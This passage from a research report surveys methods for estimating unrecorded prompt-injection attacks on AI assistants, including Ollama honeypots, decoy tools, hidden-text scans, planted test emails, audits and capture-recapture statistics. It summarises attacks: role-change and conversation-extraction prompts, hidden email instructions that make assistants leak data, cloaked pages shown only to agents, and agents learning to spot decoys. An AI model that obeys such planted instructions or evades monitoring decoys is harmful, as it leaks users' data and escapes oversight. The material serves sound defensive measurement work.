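Security researchers can also look for attacks by setting up an attractive decoy, called a honeypot, and recording who contacts it. Because a honeypot has no real users, nearly all contact with it is suspicious, which largely removes the base-rate problem that affects other detectors.

For *OllamaDrama* (2026), Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis set up four fake servers that imitated Ollama, a program that lets people run AI models on their own computers. Ollama does not ask for a password by default, and owners often leave it open to the internet by mistake. The fake servers, two in a commercial data centre and two at a university, ran no model and returned prepared answers. Over 84 days from 29 June 2026, they recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

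About 79% of the requests were only for the server's list of models or its software version. More than half of the prompts visitors sent were simple sums, probably to check whether a working model would answer. Some visitors tried conventional attacks, such as reading password files or installing software that mines cryptocurrency. Others tried to manipulate the model directly. They asked it to repeat earlier conversations, told it to pretend to be a different system, or tried to make it read files.

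Requests to the fake servers may also help explain why jailbreaks might be rarer than expected. Only 19 prompts asked for forbidden content such as drug recipes, while 501 requests tried to download altered models that no longer refuse anything. Someone who controls a server can replace a model that refuses instead of jailbreaking it.

Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection, but this is almost no evidence of how common it is, because their fake servers had no documents or email in which to plant one. HIVE-AI, an earlier decoy they describe, imitated five kinds of AI service and collected 16,682 requests in 20 days, but it also relied on attackers contacting it directly. A decoy that could catch an attack like the wobbly-table email would need a mailbox, an assistant that processes the messages in it, and a company that attackers think is worth emailing.

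Decoys can also go inside a working agent. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes giving an agent a few extra tools that no honest task requires, with tempting names, such as one for an administrator's console. If the agent calls one, somebody has probably manipulated it. This would count successful attacks, which no scan can do. The proposal treats every such call as a confirmed injection, but agents also make odd choices without an attacker. It would also miss attacks that use the agent's normal tools, as the wobbly-table email does. The best-prepared attackers on GitHub named tools that the target agent really had.

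Most decoys with "LLM" in their name are meant to catch AI agents that attack ordinary computers, not attackers of AI models. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), such agents can learn to recognise decoys. One agent correctly identified common decoys in 97% of cases when its instructions described the telltale signs, and in 19% without that help. If attackers of AI models learn to do the same, decoys will record only the careless ones.

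### What the searches cannot reach

Each search could find only certain attacks in certain places.

| Search | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Known phrases, mostly English, on public web pages | New wording, most other languages, text in images, pages behind a login |
| Google | Common phrases on public web pages | Uncommon wording, most social media |
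| Nakibly and Babo | Text that GitHub does not display | Instructions in plain sight, private projects, most comments |
| Elzer and colleagues | Direct contact with an exposed server | Anything planted for an assistant to read |

Searching for particular phrases can find instructions in plain sight but misses any that are worded differently. Searching for concealed text works in any language, but it misses instructions that a person can read. Those could be a large share, since 37.8% of the instructions in Unit 42's data were in plain view, often at the foot of a page where few people look.

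A website can also show an instruction only to AI agents and give everyone else, including Common Crawl, an innocent page. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages with instructions in the visible part of the code, the text was gone in about a third of cases. Most of these pages had probably just changed, for example because a job advertisement had expired. The researchers reloaded the pages by hand to check for this trick, but a site that recognises AI agents would also show a person the innocent page.

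For crude attacks on the public web, the scans are still the best evidence that attacks are rare. A search of a billion addresses would probably find a thief who puts a well-known phrase on a public page in English, and Khodayari and colleagues found 13 instructions aimed at stealing data. Copying such text to thousands of pages costs almost nothing, so we would expect to see far more of it if it were very profitable. Low success rates are a plausible reason it isn't. A breach report with no such cases would therefore be missing few.

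The same reasoning fails for attacks on a chosen victim. An attacker who wants one company's data can email the instruction directly to the target and has no reason to publish it where defenders can read it. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both began with an email. Scan results also vary greatly by place. The résumé scan found hidden text in roughly 1% of files, several hundred times the share of GitHub items with text aimed at AI.

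Only a mail provider or its customers can search private email. Microsoft's 60-day study of email traffic looked for links that open an AI assistant, not for hidden text in ordinary messages. A provider could adapt Nakibly and Babo's method, because white text in an email is about as easy to detect as a hidden comment on GitHub. It would have the same problem with false matches, since marketing emails routinely contain hidden text for harmless reasons. The final step would also require people to read other people's mail.

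## How to estimate the unobserved share

Suppose a breach report has 10 records of model-level exploits and 90 of conventional attacks, and that it includes 5% of all model-level exploits and 50% of all conventional attacks. The 10 records then represent 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 model-level exploits, and the 90 represent 90 ÷ 0.5 = 180 conventional attacks. Model-level exploits therefore make up 53% of all attacks, although they are only 10% of the records.

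The unobserved share is one minus the detection probability, so in this example 95% of model-level exploits and 50% of conventional attacks are missing from the records. For a given set of records, the true mix depends only on the ratio between the two detection probabilities. Here that ratio is 10 to 1, so with 10 model-level and 90 conventional records, model-level exploits would make up about 53% of all attacks.

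| How much likelier a conventional attack is to be recorded | True share of model-level exploits |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 10% |
| 2 times | 18% |
| 5 times | 36% |
| 9 times | 50% |
| 10 times | 53% |
| 50 times | 85% |

Someone who believes these attacks are hidden can choose a ratio of 50 and get the answer they expect, as can someone who believes they are rare and chooses 1. The arithmetic is useful only if somebody measures the detection probability. The worked examples below also use invented numbers, except where a named study supplies them.

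When a report records no cases, dividing the count by the detection probability gives zero, so the estimate needs a different calculation. If each exploit has a 5% chance of being recorded, 58 exploits would produce no recorded cases about one time in 20. A reader who finds no cases can therefore be fairly confident that there were fewer than about 60, but cannot conclude that there were none. Dividing 3 by the detection probability gives nearly the same limit.

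### Planting test attacks

A company can measure part of its own detection probability by attacking itself. Suppose a large retailer uses an assistant like the furniture shop's. Over six months, testers hide instructions in 50 ordinary-looking customer emails. Each email makes the assistant send made-up addresses from fake orders to a mailbox the testers control. The staff, who don't know about the tests, recognise 4 of the 50 as attacks, or 8%. In the same six months, they recognise 12 real attacks. If they catch real attacks at the same rate, about 12 ÷ 0.08 = 150 took place.

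An estimate based on four catches is imprecise. The 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 3% to 19%, so the 12 real attacks caught could represent anywhere from 64 to 380 in total. Even that range is too narrow, because it accounts for chance in the tests but not in the 12 real catches. With 500 tests and 40 catches, the estimate would still be 150, but the range would shrink to about 110 to 200.

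Tests count only if the attack works, because the detection probability applies only to exploits that happened. If the assistant had ignored 20 of the 50 emails, the staff would have caught 4 of 30 successful attacks, or 13%, and the estimate would fall to 90.

Planted tests can also misrepresent real attacks, in either direction. For example, tests do no damage that could lead to their discovery later, but a real thief might use the stolen addresses for scam calls, and a customer might complain. If later damage reveals another 12% of real attacks, the company eventually learns of 20%, and 12 known attacks represent 60 real ones instead of 150.

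The estimate will be too low if testers copy attacks that are easy to spot. Suppose 200 real attacks take place, 100 of them crude and 100 subtle, and the staff catch 30% of the crude ones and 2% of the subtle ones, or 32 in all. Testers who plant only crude attacks would measure a detection probability of 30% and estimate 107 real attacks, about half the true number. Testers could instead borrow the successful attacks from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, but to win, most of those had to leave no sign of the attack in the agent's final reply. Real attackers may take less care, which would make the estimate too high.

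Staff behavior can also change during the test. An employee who finds one planted email may read later emails more carefully, which would raise her catch rate above its usual level. Testers can check for this by comparing catch rates in the first and last weeks.

Finally, these tests cover only the first three of the five steps between an exploit and a statistic: a surviving trace, somebody noticing, and a correct diagnosis. They can't measure the last two, reporting and coding, because an honest company wouldn't report a drill to a regulator as a real breach. If the retailer reported a quarter of the 8% of attacks it recognised, and compilers coded half of those as model-level, only 1% of attacks would appear in the statistics as model-level.

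### Auditing sessions at random

An audit can find exploits that nobody noticed when they happened. The company draws sessions (single conversations or tasks) at random from its logs, and trained reviewers read them in full. Random selection is essential because a review of sessions that drew complaints would find only the exploits that people notice.

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 sessions and find no exploit. If the true rate were *r*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *r*) to the power 3,000. At a rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 5%, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 0.1%. For any sample with no exploits, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of sessions.

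Reviewers also miss exploits. If they recognise only half of those they read, the audit is equivalent to a perfect review of 1,500 sessions, and the upper limit doubles to 0.2%. For a retailer with a million sessions a year, limits of 0.1% and 0.2% mean 1,000 and 2,000 exploits, so the clean audit doesn't rule out a serious problem. The company can measure the reviewers' catch rate by mixing known attacks into the sessions they read, though again the planted attacks may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

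Even careful reviewers will find some sessions unclear. If 40% of the 3,000 stayed undecided, the same share as in Yun and colleagues' simulated bank, the 0.1% limit would no longer hold, because any of those 1,200 sessions could be exploits. The retailer would have to report the undecided share beside the limit.

Audits take much longer when exploits are very rare. At five minutes a session, reading 3,000 sessions takes 250 hours. Showing that fewer than one session in a million contains an exploit would require reading three million sessions, which would take 250,000 hours.

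A company can use those hours better by sampling only sessions where a particular harm could occur. Suppose the assistant sent something outside the company in only 20,000 of the million sessions. If perfect reviewers checked 3,000 of those and found no leaks, the upper limit would be about 20 leaks by that route for the year, compared with 1,000 under the general audit. This audit would not cover exploits that send nothing out, such as an undeserved refund, so refunds would need a separate sample.

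### Correcting a detector's count

Software can read every session, but it flags some harmless ones and misses some attacks. In 1978 the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening, where some healthy people test positive and some sick people test negative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula for this correction when language models grade other models' output.

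A detector flags some real attacks and some harmless items. If *b* is the true share of attacks, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the flagged share *q* is

*q* = *s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*).

Solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Analysts can estimate the share of items that are attacks by subtracting the flags that harmless items alone would produce, then scaling up for the attacks the detector misses. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99.5% flags 1.2% of a company's incoming documents. Its false-alarm rate is 0.5%, so the estimate is (1.2% − 0.5%) ÷ (70% − 0.5%), or about 1.0%. Among 100,000 documents, that is about 1,000 attacks. The detector caught about 700 of them and also flagged about 500 harmless documents.

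A small error in the specificity changes the answer completely.

| Specificity | Estimated share of attacks, with 1.2% flagged and 70% sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% |
| 99.5% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.3% |
| 98.8% | 0 |
| 98.5% | −0.4% |

At a specificity of 98.8%, false alarms alone would explain every flag. At 98.5%, the formula gives a negative share, which is impossible, so either at least one assumption is wrong or the sample is unrepresentative by chance. The epidemiology firm Ausvet, which offers the calculation as an online tool, treats a result below zero as a sign that the assumed sensitivity and specificity do not fit the data.

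A company therefore has to test the detector on many harmless items. If it tests 1,000 and gets five false alarms, the measured false alarm rate is 0.5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The estimated share of attacks could then be anything from almost nothing to 1.5%, even if the company knows the detector's sensitivity exactly.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction to study whether the items that AI systems recommend exist in a catalogue. On one data set the specificity rested on only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected results fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a model judge whether pairs of items from different reviews of a paper were similar. It measured the specificity as 91 correct answers out of 94, or 96.8%, and set the estimate to zero whenever the model flagged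 less than 3.2% of pairs. Such a zero means that the detector cannot separate the true share from its own false alarms, so it is not evidence that there were no cases.

Low sensitivity causes a different problem, because a detector that misses most cases may flag none, and no formula can scale up a zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automatic judge that checked AI agents handling transactions in commercial use and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. If such a judge flags 10% of an agent's work, the study calculates that the true defect share is 29% to 56%, as a rough order of magnitude. In the study's main batch, however, the judge had flagged nothing, so the true share could not be calculated this way. A company whose prompt-injection detector has never raised an alarm can't estimate its share of attacks either, unless it knows that the detector works.

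The correction works well where attacks are fairly common, such as in résumés, about 1% of which contain hidden text. The hand checks by Zhang and colleagues imply a specificity of about 99.8% for their first detector, which is good enough, although they could not measure how many cases it missed. The correction is unsuitable for everyday traffic to a model, where attacks are much rarer. If one request in 100,000 is malicious, the detector in the earlier base-rate example would flag 0.1009% of all requests. A tester who measured its false-alarm rate as 0.101% instead of 0.1% would estimate a negative share of malicious requests.

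### An estimator tested on hidden cases

An estimate of unseen events is hard to check because nobody knows the true number. Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data*, avoided this problem by hiding events they already knew about. They collected 4.9 million road-crash records from four American states and removed any field that gave away whether a crash involved an animal. They then trained models to recognise animal collisions from ordinary details, such as the hour, the lighting and whether only one vehicle was involved.

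The first test used samples in which the true share of animal collisions ranged from 2% to 20%. Simply counting the crashes the model flagged gave an average error of 1.27 percentage points. A correction with the same formula as Rogan and Gladen's reduced the error to 0.08 points.

They then relabelled some known wildlife crashes in Colorado's records as ordinary ones and used a related method, based on the model's probability scores, to estimate how many were missing. With half of the cases hidden, the true gap was 1.91 percentage points and the estimate was 1.89. With three-quarters hidden, the true gap was 2.86 points and the estimate was 2.84.

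The match is impressive, but the test was easier than the real task because the model appears to have learned from the complete records before the researchers hid any. An agency with gaps in its files has no complete records to learn from. Bello and colleagues partly answer this objection by retraining the model on the incomplete records in another experiment. With half of the wildlife crashes hidden, it still flagged 86% of the hidden ones.

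The method sometimes failed badly in a new state. A model trained on three states and applied to the fourth estimated Colorado's 3.8% as 3.6%, but it put Iowa's 14% at 1% to 3% and Illinois's 5.3% at practically zero. The researchers also warn that the estimate gets worse if an agency's missing crashes differ in kind from the recorded ones.

Both weaknesses matter for model-level exploitation. A detector trained on researchers' demonstrations and then used on a company's private email has the same problem as the model that was moved to Illinois. The unrecorded exploits also probably differ from the recorded ones, since concealed attacks are less likely to be recorded. A company could still repeat the experiment by withholding some of its confirmed cases from its estimator. If the estimator failed to recover them, its estimate of the unrecorded exploits should not be trusted either.

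### What overlapping lists can reveal

Researchers can compare two incomplete lists of the same kind of event to estimate how many events are missing from both. Biologists developed the method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, catch a second group and see how many carry marks.

Suppose a regulator lists 60 model-level exploits in a year, a group of incident-response firms lists 40, and 8 events appear on both lists. The regulator's list contains 8 of the firms' 40 events, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all events, the total is 60 ÷ 0.2 = 300. The two lists together contain 92 different events, so about 208 are on neither.

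The simple formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small and gives no answer when it is zero. Statisticians often use Chapman's version instead, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result: 61 × 41 ÷ 9 − 1, or about 277. A rough 95% interval runs from 140 to 420.

The result also depends on matching the records correctly. If two more of the firms' cases were also on the regulator's list but described differently, the overlap would be 10 and the simple estimate 240. If instead three of the eight matches were mistaken, the estimate would be 480. Matching is hard with breach reports because their records are anonymous.

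The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an event's presence on one does not change its chance of being on the other. Lists of security incidents often are not. Response firms may advise their clients to notify the regulator, which makes events on the firms' list more likely to appear on the regulator's. If this raised the overlap from 8 to 20, the estimate would fall to 120, although the true total was still 300. Dependence can also reduce the overlap. If clients hired response firms mainly to keep incidents quiet, the overlap might be 2, and the estimate would be 1,200.

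The usual form of the method also assumes that every event is equally easy to catch. Suppose 300 exploits take place. A hundred are loud, and each list catches half of them. The other 200 are quiet, and each list catches 5%. Each list then has 60 events, with about 25 in common. The formula gives roughly 140, less than half of the true number, even though the lists were compiled independently. Nearly all the shared events are loud ones, which makes both lists look more complete than they are.

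If another 1,000 exploits left no trace anywhere, neither list would change and the estimate would stay at 140. Capture–recapture estimates how many events the lists missed by chance, so it leaves out events that no list could have caught. A random audit would be a valuable second list because it gives every logged session the same chance of selection. This removes the bias between loud and quiet events if reviewers recognise both equally well.

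The two detectors in the résumé study provide two such lists. Based on the hand checks, the first found about 683 real attempts and the second about 558, with 517 found by both. The formula gives a total of about 737, which would mean that only 13 attempts escaped both detectors. That figure is almost certainly too low, because both detectors rely on GPT-5 and on text extracted from the same PDFs. The hand check of unflagged résumés was too small to confirm this.

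As Kumar and colleagues warn, the duplicates they merged in the Agent Incident Registry do not support this kind of calculation. Typically, a researcher publishes a flaw on a blog, a journalist writes it up and an incident database links to the article, so all three entries trace back to a single discovery. If two such sources each listed 100 events and shared 60, the formula would give an estimate of only 27 missing events. Those would mostly be more researchers' findings, not undetected thefts, which have no blog post for other sources to copy.

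### Counting Dutch ransomware

*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a crime that is easy to notice. It matches three lists of Dutch companies attacked from 2019 to 2022: 434 police reports, 69 cases from a leading incident-response firm, and 61 names from the websites where ransomware gangs publish data stolen from victims who don't pay. Together, the lists contain 477 different attacks.

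With a third list, the researchers no longer had to assume that every pair of lists was independent. They could estimate, for example, how much more likely the response firm's clients were than other companies to go to the police. Large firms are more likely to be on all three lists, so the researchers also divided the companies by size. The assumption of equal catchability then had to hold only among companies of similar size.

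| Company size | Attacks on at least one list | Estimated total | Share observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 250 employees | 57 | 138 | 41% |
| 51 to 250 employees | 88 | 219 | 40% |
| Up to 50 employees | 332 | 2,705 | 12%, unreliable |

Meurs and colleagues reject their own estimate for small companies because the interval is too wide, from about 1,270 to 7,060 unseen attacks. Small companies appeared on more than one list too rarely to give a stable estimate.

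The estimates for larger companies also depend on which links the model includes. When the researchers left out the link between the police and the response firm, the estimated number of unseen attacks fell from 81 to 72 for large companies and from 131 to 111 for medium ones. A drop is expected when linked lists are treated as independent. When they added a link between the police and the leak sites, the estimates rose to 169 and 274. The model with this extra link fits slightly better by one standard measure but worse by another. The researchers chose the model without it, partly because its estimates stayed near 81 and 130 when they left out small companies. Their choice is reasonable, but the alternative is also defensible and roughly doubles the estimated number of unseen attacks.

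They also found that their results closely matched a business survey by Statistics Netherlands. For large companies, though, they estimated a yearly risk of 1.3%, while the survey averaged 3.2% over 2021 and 2022. They suggest the survey may include attempted attacks and companies that suffered indirectly through a supplier.

Ransomware is close to the best case for this method because victims always find out about the attack and gangs sometimes publish victims' names. Repeating the study for model-level exploitation would require lists compiled by people who could recognise a manipulated model. Even then, an estimate like the Dutch one would mainly cover noticeable exploits.

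### Asking victims and comparing laws

Criminologists have long checked police figures by asking a random sample of people whether they were victims of crime and whether they reported it. In surveys collected by Meurs and colleagues, the rate of reporting online fraud to the police was 11.5% in the UK, 14% in the United States and 13.4% in Portugal. At those rates, the number of victims would be roughly seven to nine times the police count.

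Such multipliers carry over badly from one crime to another. Mengesha and colleagues applied one to investment scams that use deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people. American research had found that about 4.8% of consumer-fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints. Mengesha and colleagues therefore multiplied the complaints in the FBI's figures by about 20, which gave roughly 1.24 million victims in 2025. But the 4.8% comes from surveys conducted between 2005 and 2017, and people who lose their savings may complain more readily than those who lose $30, which would make the estimate too high. The FBI also receives only some of the complaints that the 4.8% covers, which would make it too low. The researchers have low confidence in the estimate.

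For model-level exploitation, a survey corrects for only one of the five steps, the decision to report. Suppose a police force has 14 reports of manipulated assistants, and a survey finds that 14% of people who know they were victims report it, which implies 100 such victims. If only one victim in ten realises what happened, the true number is 1,000, and the survey misses the other 900. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people noticed something odd in about 9% of cases under the weakest warning, so one in ten is not an extreme assumption. Some respondents will also blame an attacker for an agent's own mistake, which would inflate the survey's estimate.

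Reporting laws offer another way to estimate what companies keep quiet. *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) divides data breaches into four levels: public, disclosed to somebody but not public, detected but not disclosed, and undetected. Because American states have different notification laws, the paper compares the number of public breaches per company across states, sector by sector.

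States whose attorney general publishes companies' notification letters had 43% more public breaches. States that required companies to inform credit agencies had 34% more. States that let a company stay silent if it judged that customers faced no reasonable risk of harm had 21% fewer. The model predicted 1,264 public breaches for 2015 if every state had the strictest combination of these rules, compared with the 781 that the public learned of.

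The calculation attributes the differences between states to their laws, which assumes that companies in the same sector suffer breaches at the same rate in every state. Data sets also record a breach in the state where the company has its headquarters, even if it happened elsewhere. When Bisogni and colleagues repeated the analysis without finance and business, the sectors with the most multistate companies, the effects had the same direction. Their exact sizes are uncertain. The interval for the effect of publishing the letters runs from 7% to 93% more breaches.

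Companies had detected the 483 extra breaches and would have disclosed them under stricter laws. The estimate excludes undetected breaches and those that companies illegally conceal. The researchers found that retailers and other businesses had the lowest breach rate but the highest share of hacking, which suggests that they were failing to notice many of their breaches.

A similar comparison could estimate how many exploits go undetected because of missing logs. Some companies keep the full text of what their agents read and write, while others keep only identifiers. If companies with full logs found five times as many exploits per million sessions, and were otherwise alike, the others would be missing at least 80% of theirs. But the two groups would seldom be so alike. Companies with full logs may have better security teams, which find more exploits, or more valuable data, which attracts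 more attacks. A fairer test would follow the same company before and after it started keeping full logs.

Changes in reporting rules can also make a data series already in use unreliable. Bello and colleagues write that in 2013 North Dakota stopped requiring reports of crashes without injury, and the yearly number of recorded wildlife collisions fell from 3,488 to 133. Readers could not tell from the count alone that drivers were still hitting animals.

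### Comparing trends, and when to give no figure

It can be easier to tell whether a problem is growing than how large it is. If a database records 5% of exploits every year and its count rises from 10 to 20, real exploits have doubled from 200 to 400. They have also doubled if it records 1% or 50% every year, because a constant detection probability cancels out. But if the probability rises from 5% to 10% over the same period, for example because more companies know what to look for, there were 200 exploits in each year and no growth.

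Mengesha and colleagues built a monitoring framework around such comparisons in 2026. An analyst first writes a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts, and over what period. She then estimates the harm and the exposure (the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred) in each of two periods and compares their growth. If recorded exploits doubled while agent sessions tripled, the risk per session fell by a third, provided detection stayed the same.

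| | Exposure is growing | Exposure is shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure is rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure is falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The researchers' main case was conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They estimated that these rose in America from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations in which users sought support about self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million. Total harm grew, but harm per conversation fell by almost half. The framework's label for this is "mitigating". After allowing for errors in all four estimates, the researchers gave that label a weight of only 59%.

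The analyst is also allowed to give no estimate, and does so if the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom or if experts can't agree. Mengesha and colleagues count this as a finding, because a regulator can learn from it which data are missing.

That result covers AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, a category that includes any use of AI by the attacker. Verizon's count of breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while its count for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attributed the fall to noise and to changes in which organisations contributed data. They could not estimate exposure either, because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks mostly go unreported. Nakibly and Babo's monthly counts of attacks on public GitHub projects come close to the missing exposure figure for that narrow setting,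 but no equivalent exists for private email.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a related model that also corrects for late reports. Suppose that, in past years, 40% of a quarter's incidents had reached the database three months later. If the latest quarter has 12 at the same point, the expected final count is 30. The model also uses Google search trends to help separate a real rise in harm from a burst of media attention. Both corrections apply only to incidents that somebody eventually reports, so they don't account for those that nobody notices.

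Suppose an expert believes that each of the five steps from exploit to statistic has a 20% to 80% chance of happening. Multiplying the five chances gives a detection probability between 0.03% and 33%, so if 12 exploits were recorded, the real number could be from 37 to 37,500. The upper bound is about 1,000 times the lower, so under the abstention rule the expert should not give an estimate.

If the retailer is typical, its 50 planted tests put the combined probability of the first three steps at between 3% and 19%. If the expert keeps the range of 20% to 80% each for reporting and for coding, the detection probability lies between 0.13% and 12%. The top of the range is now about 95 times the bottom, just inside the limit, and 12 records represent between 100 and 9,500 exploits. Both ranges exaggerate the uncertainty somewhat, because the steps are unlikely to all be at their extremes at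 once. Still, 50 test emails would have narrowed the range about tenfold. A second figure, such as the share of recognised attacks that companies report, would narrow it further.

Each method needs different data, and each leaves some exploits out of reach.

| Method | Data needed | Who could run it | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted tests | Test attacks that work, and counts of tests and real attacks that staff caught | A company that uses AI agents, with hired testers | Real attacks unlike the tests; what happens after a company recognises an attack |
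| Random audit | Full logs of randomly chosen sessions, and the reviewers' catch rate | A company, or a model provider where its contracts allow | Exploits whose traces the log does not keep; rates too low for the sample |
| Detector correction | The flagged share, plus many labelled attacks and harmless items from the same source | Model providers, email services, recruitment firms | Attacks that the detector can't recognise; any rate smaller than the error in the false-alarm rate |
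| Overlapping lists | Two or more lists with enough detail to match events | Regulators or police working with incident-response firms | Events that no list could catch |
| Victim survey | A random sample of people or companies, asked what happened and whether they reported it | A national statistics office | Victims who don't know that they are victims |
| Comparison of laws or logging rules | Counts under different rules, and the number of companies or sessions behind each | Academic researchers, regulators | Undetected events, and those that companies conceal in defiance of the rules |
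| Trend comparison | Harm and exposure estimates for two periods, collected in the same way | Bodies that monitor AI incidents | The absolute number; any change in how well the record catches events |
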